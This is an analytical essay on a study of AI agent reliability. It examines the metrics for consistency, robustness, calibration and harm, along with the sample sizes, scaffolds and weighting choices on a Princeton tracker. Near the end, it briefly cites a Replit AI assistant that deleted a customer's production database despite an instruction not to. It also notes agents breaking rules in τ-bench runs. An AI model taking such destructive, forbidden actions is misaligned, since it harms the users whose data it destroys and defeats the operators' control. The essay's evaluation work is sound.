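Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, fails four times out of five but still scores well on consistency and robustness, because it fails the same tasks every time, however they are worded. On GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents on Princeton's *Benchmark* page has 12.9% accuracy but ties for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. GPT-5.5 has 62.8% accuracy on GAIA but an outcome consistency of only 0.60, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model.

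### How much weight the scores can bear

With only 26 tasks, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way as an estimate of its accuracy on similar tasks. The number of runs also looks smaller than the 130 the paper reports. No whole number of successes in 130 runs gives 79.5%, but 62 successes in 78 runs does, which would be three runs per task. The other two agents' scores are also consistent with three runs per task.

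The outcome consistency score depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its runs sometimes agree by chance, which makes it look more consistent than it is. Its expected score is 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three. Correcting for this lowers GPT-5.5's score from 0.83 to about 0.74. An earlier version of the formula made scores too low because it gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. It was corrected after four readers independently reported the mistake.

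The test of robustness to faults was mild. It made a fifth of the agent's tool calls fail, but according to the procedure printed in the paper, the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. A failure reached the agent only if all three retries failed, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls has an 81% chance of encountering no failures, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that agents handle broken tools well.

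The rewordings may have made the test too harsh. GPT-4o wrote them with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments, and the paper mentions no check that each one kept the original meaning. If a rewording dropped a necessary detail, the agent lost marks for failing a task it didn't have enough information to complete.

Each benchmark also had only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, from the same research group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better at reproducing scientific papers with a scaffold built on Claude Code than with the group's own, especially after corrections to the grading. The GAIA scaffold at first let agents find the answers in a file next to the task or on public websites, and it lacked a software component, so they failed every task with a spreadsheet. The researchers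 fixed these problems for the final version, but an operator with a different scaffold could still get a different profile.

The overall score depends on its weights. Two agents on the tracker tie at 0.76, with accuracies of 28% and 47%. If predictability counted twice, the more accurate one would lead by 0.76 to 0.72. A review on PREreview, a site for comments on research that has not yet appeared in a journal, criticised the lack of guidance on choosing weights and questioned whether the score counts related properties twice.

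Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the overall score is 0.92, so the score ranks the agents much as accuracy does. This is partly because of the Brier score, which can rise with accuracy even when an agent's confidence doesn't distinguish one task from another. An agent with accuracy A that always states A as its confidence gets 1 − A(1 − A), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.99 at 99%. On GAIA, only two of the 15 agents clearly beat the score they would have got by always stating their accuracy as their confidence.

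The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is also hard to interpret because the two scales are not comparable. The least accurate agent succeeds 17% of the time but has an overall reliability score of 0.69, which leaves so little room above it that even a large improvement in behaviour would appear as a shallow slope. The separate metrics are more informative. On GAIA, discrimination has a weak negative correlation with accuracy, about −0.3, and an agent with 79% accuracy scores only 0.57 on discrimination. An operator who planned to rely on that agent's confidence would need to know this score as well as its accuracy.

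### Does enough capability make the metrics redundant?

One objection to this approach is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can state full confidence every time and be right.

The objection also has force short of perfection. Outcome consistency equals 1 − 4 × E[q(1 − q)], where q is the chance of failing a given task and E is the average over tasks. For a given accuracy A, this is lowest when all tasks are equally hard, and it then equals (2A − 1)²:

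| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 |

At 99% accuracy, measuring outcome consistency separately adds almost no information. High scores on calibration and the Brier score are also easy to get, since an agent that always states full confidence gets 0.99 on both. High accuracy also implies some robustness if it was measured in real use. For example, if half of all users write in an unusual style, the subgroup bound limits the failure rate on their requests to 2%.

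Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument is correct in the limit but call it "practically vacuous", because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. They argue that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to manage than failures that change from run to run. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that autonomous, high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

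The reply is convincing for the agents in the study. The most accurate one succeeds 80% of the time, and at that level outcome consistency could be anywhere between 0.36 and 1. The objection will be stronger on any task where accuracy approaches 99%, and operators could then stop measuring outcome consistency there. But an agent with 99% accuracy can still fail every member of a group that makes up 1% of its users, be fully confident each time, and vary widely in what it costs to run. High accuracy also doesn't limit how much harm the remaining failures do.

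### How bad a failure is

Accuracy counts all failures equally, and consistency measures only whether they recur, so neither measures how severe they are. Rabanser and colleagues describe two agents that manage files, each with 80% accuracy. When the first fails, it misnames a folder or misplaces a file, while the second has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

A more accurate agent can therefore be the more expensive one. Suppose one agent fails on 5% of tasks and each failure costs $10 to fix. Another fails on only 1%, but one in a hundred of its failures costs $100,000 and the rest cost $10. The average cost per task is $0.50 for the first agent and about $10.10 for the second. A test of 1,000 tasks would probably not reveal the difference, since the second agent has about a 90% chance of finishing the test without a $100,000 failure.

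The study's harm metric addresses this question, but only roughly. It weights violations of low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the worst possible act counts as much as four minor ones. GPT-4o rates the severity from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe scores of 6 to 8 as high and give the exposure of personal data as an example, but the metric gives these scores the medium weight. GPT-4o also makes errors, and the paper does not compare its judgments with human ones.

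Combining frequency and severity can hide the worst cases even within the safety dimension. GPT-5.5 has a combined safety score of 0.96 on τ-bench. It broke a rule in five of 78 runs, and those five violations have an average weight of 0.6. That is above the weight for medium severity, so at least one must be in the highest class. This fits poorly with the paper's summary that most violations are of low to moderate severity, although five cases are too few to contradict it.

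Small tests cannot establish how often severe failures happen. If an agent had committed no severe violations on the 26 airline tasks, the 95% upper bound on its rate of severe violations on such tasks would still be 11%. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a customer's production database despite an instruction not to. They argue that an analysis of error severity could have exposed the weakness before release. However, they matched the incident to their metrics afterwards, and a test would have needed enough tasks of the right kind for the error to occur.

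An operator can instead define classes of severity in advance and set a separate limit for each. The billing company's 2.5% limit excludes minor failures, but it puts misstating the refund rules in the same class as disclosing someone's account data. If the company will tolerate disclosure in no more than one conversation in 1,000, it needs 2,995 conversations without a disclosure, instead of the 119 without a serious failure that were enough for the 2.5% limit.
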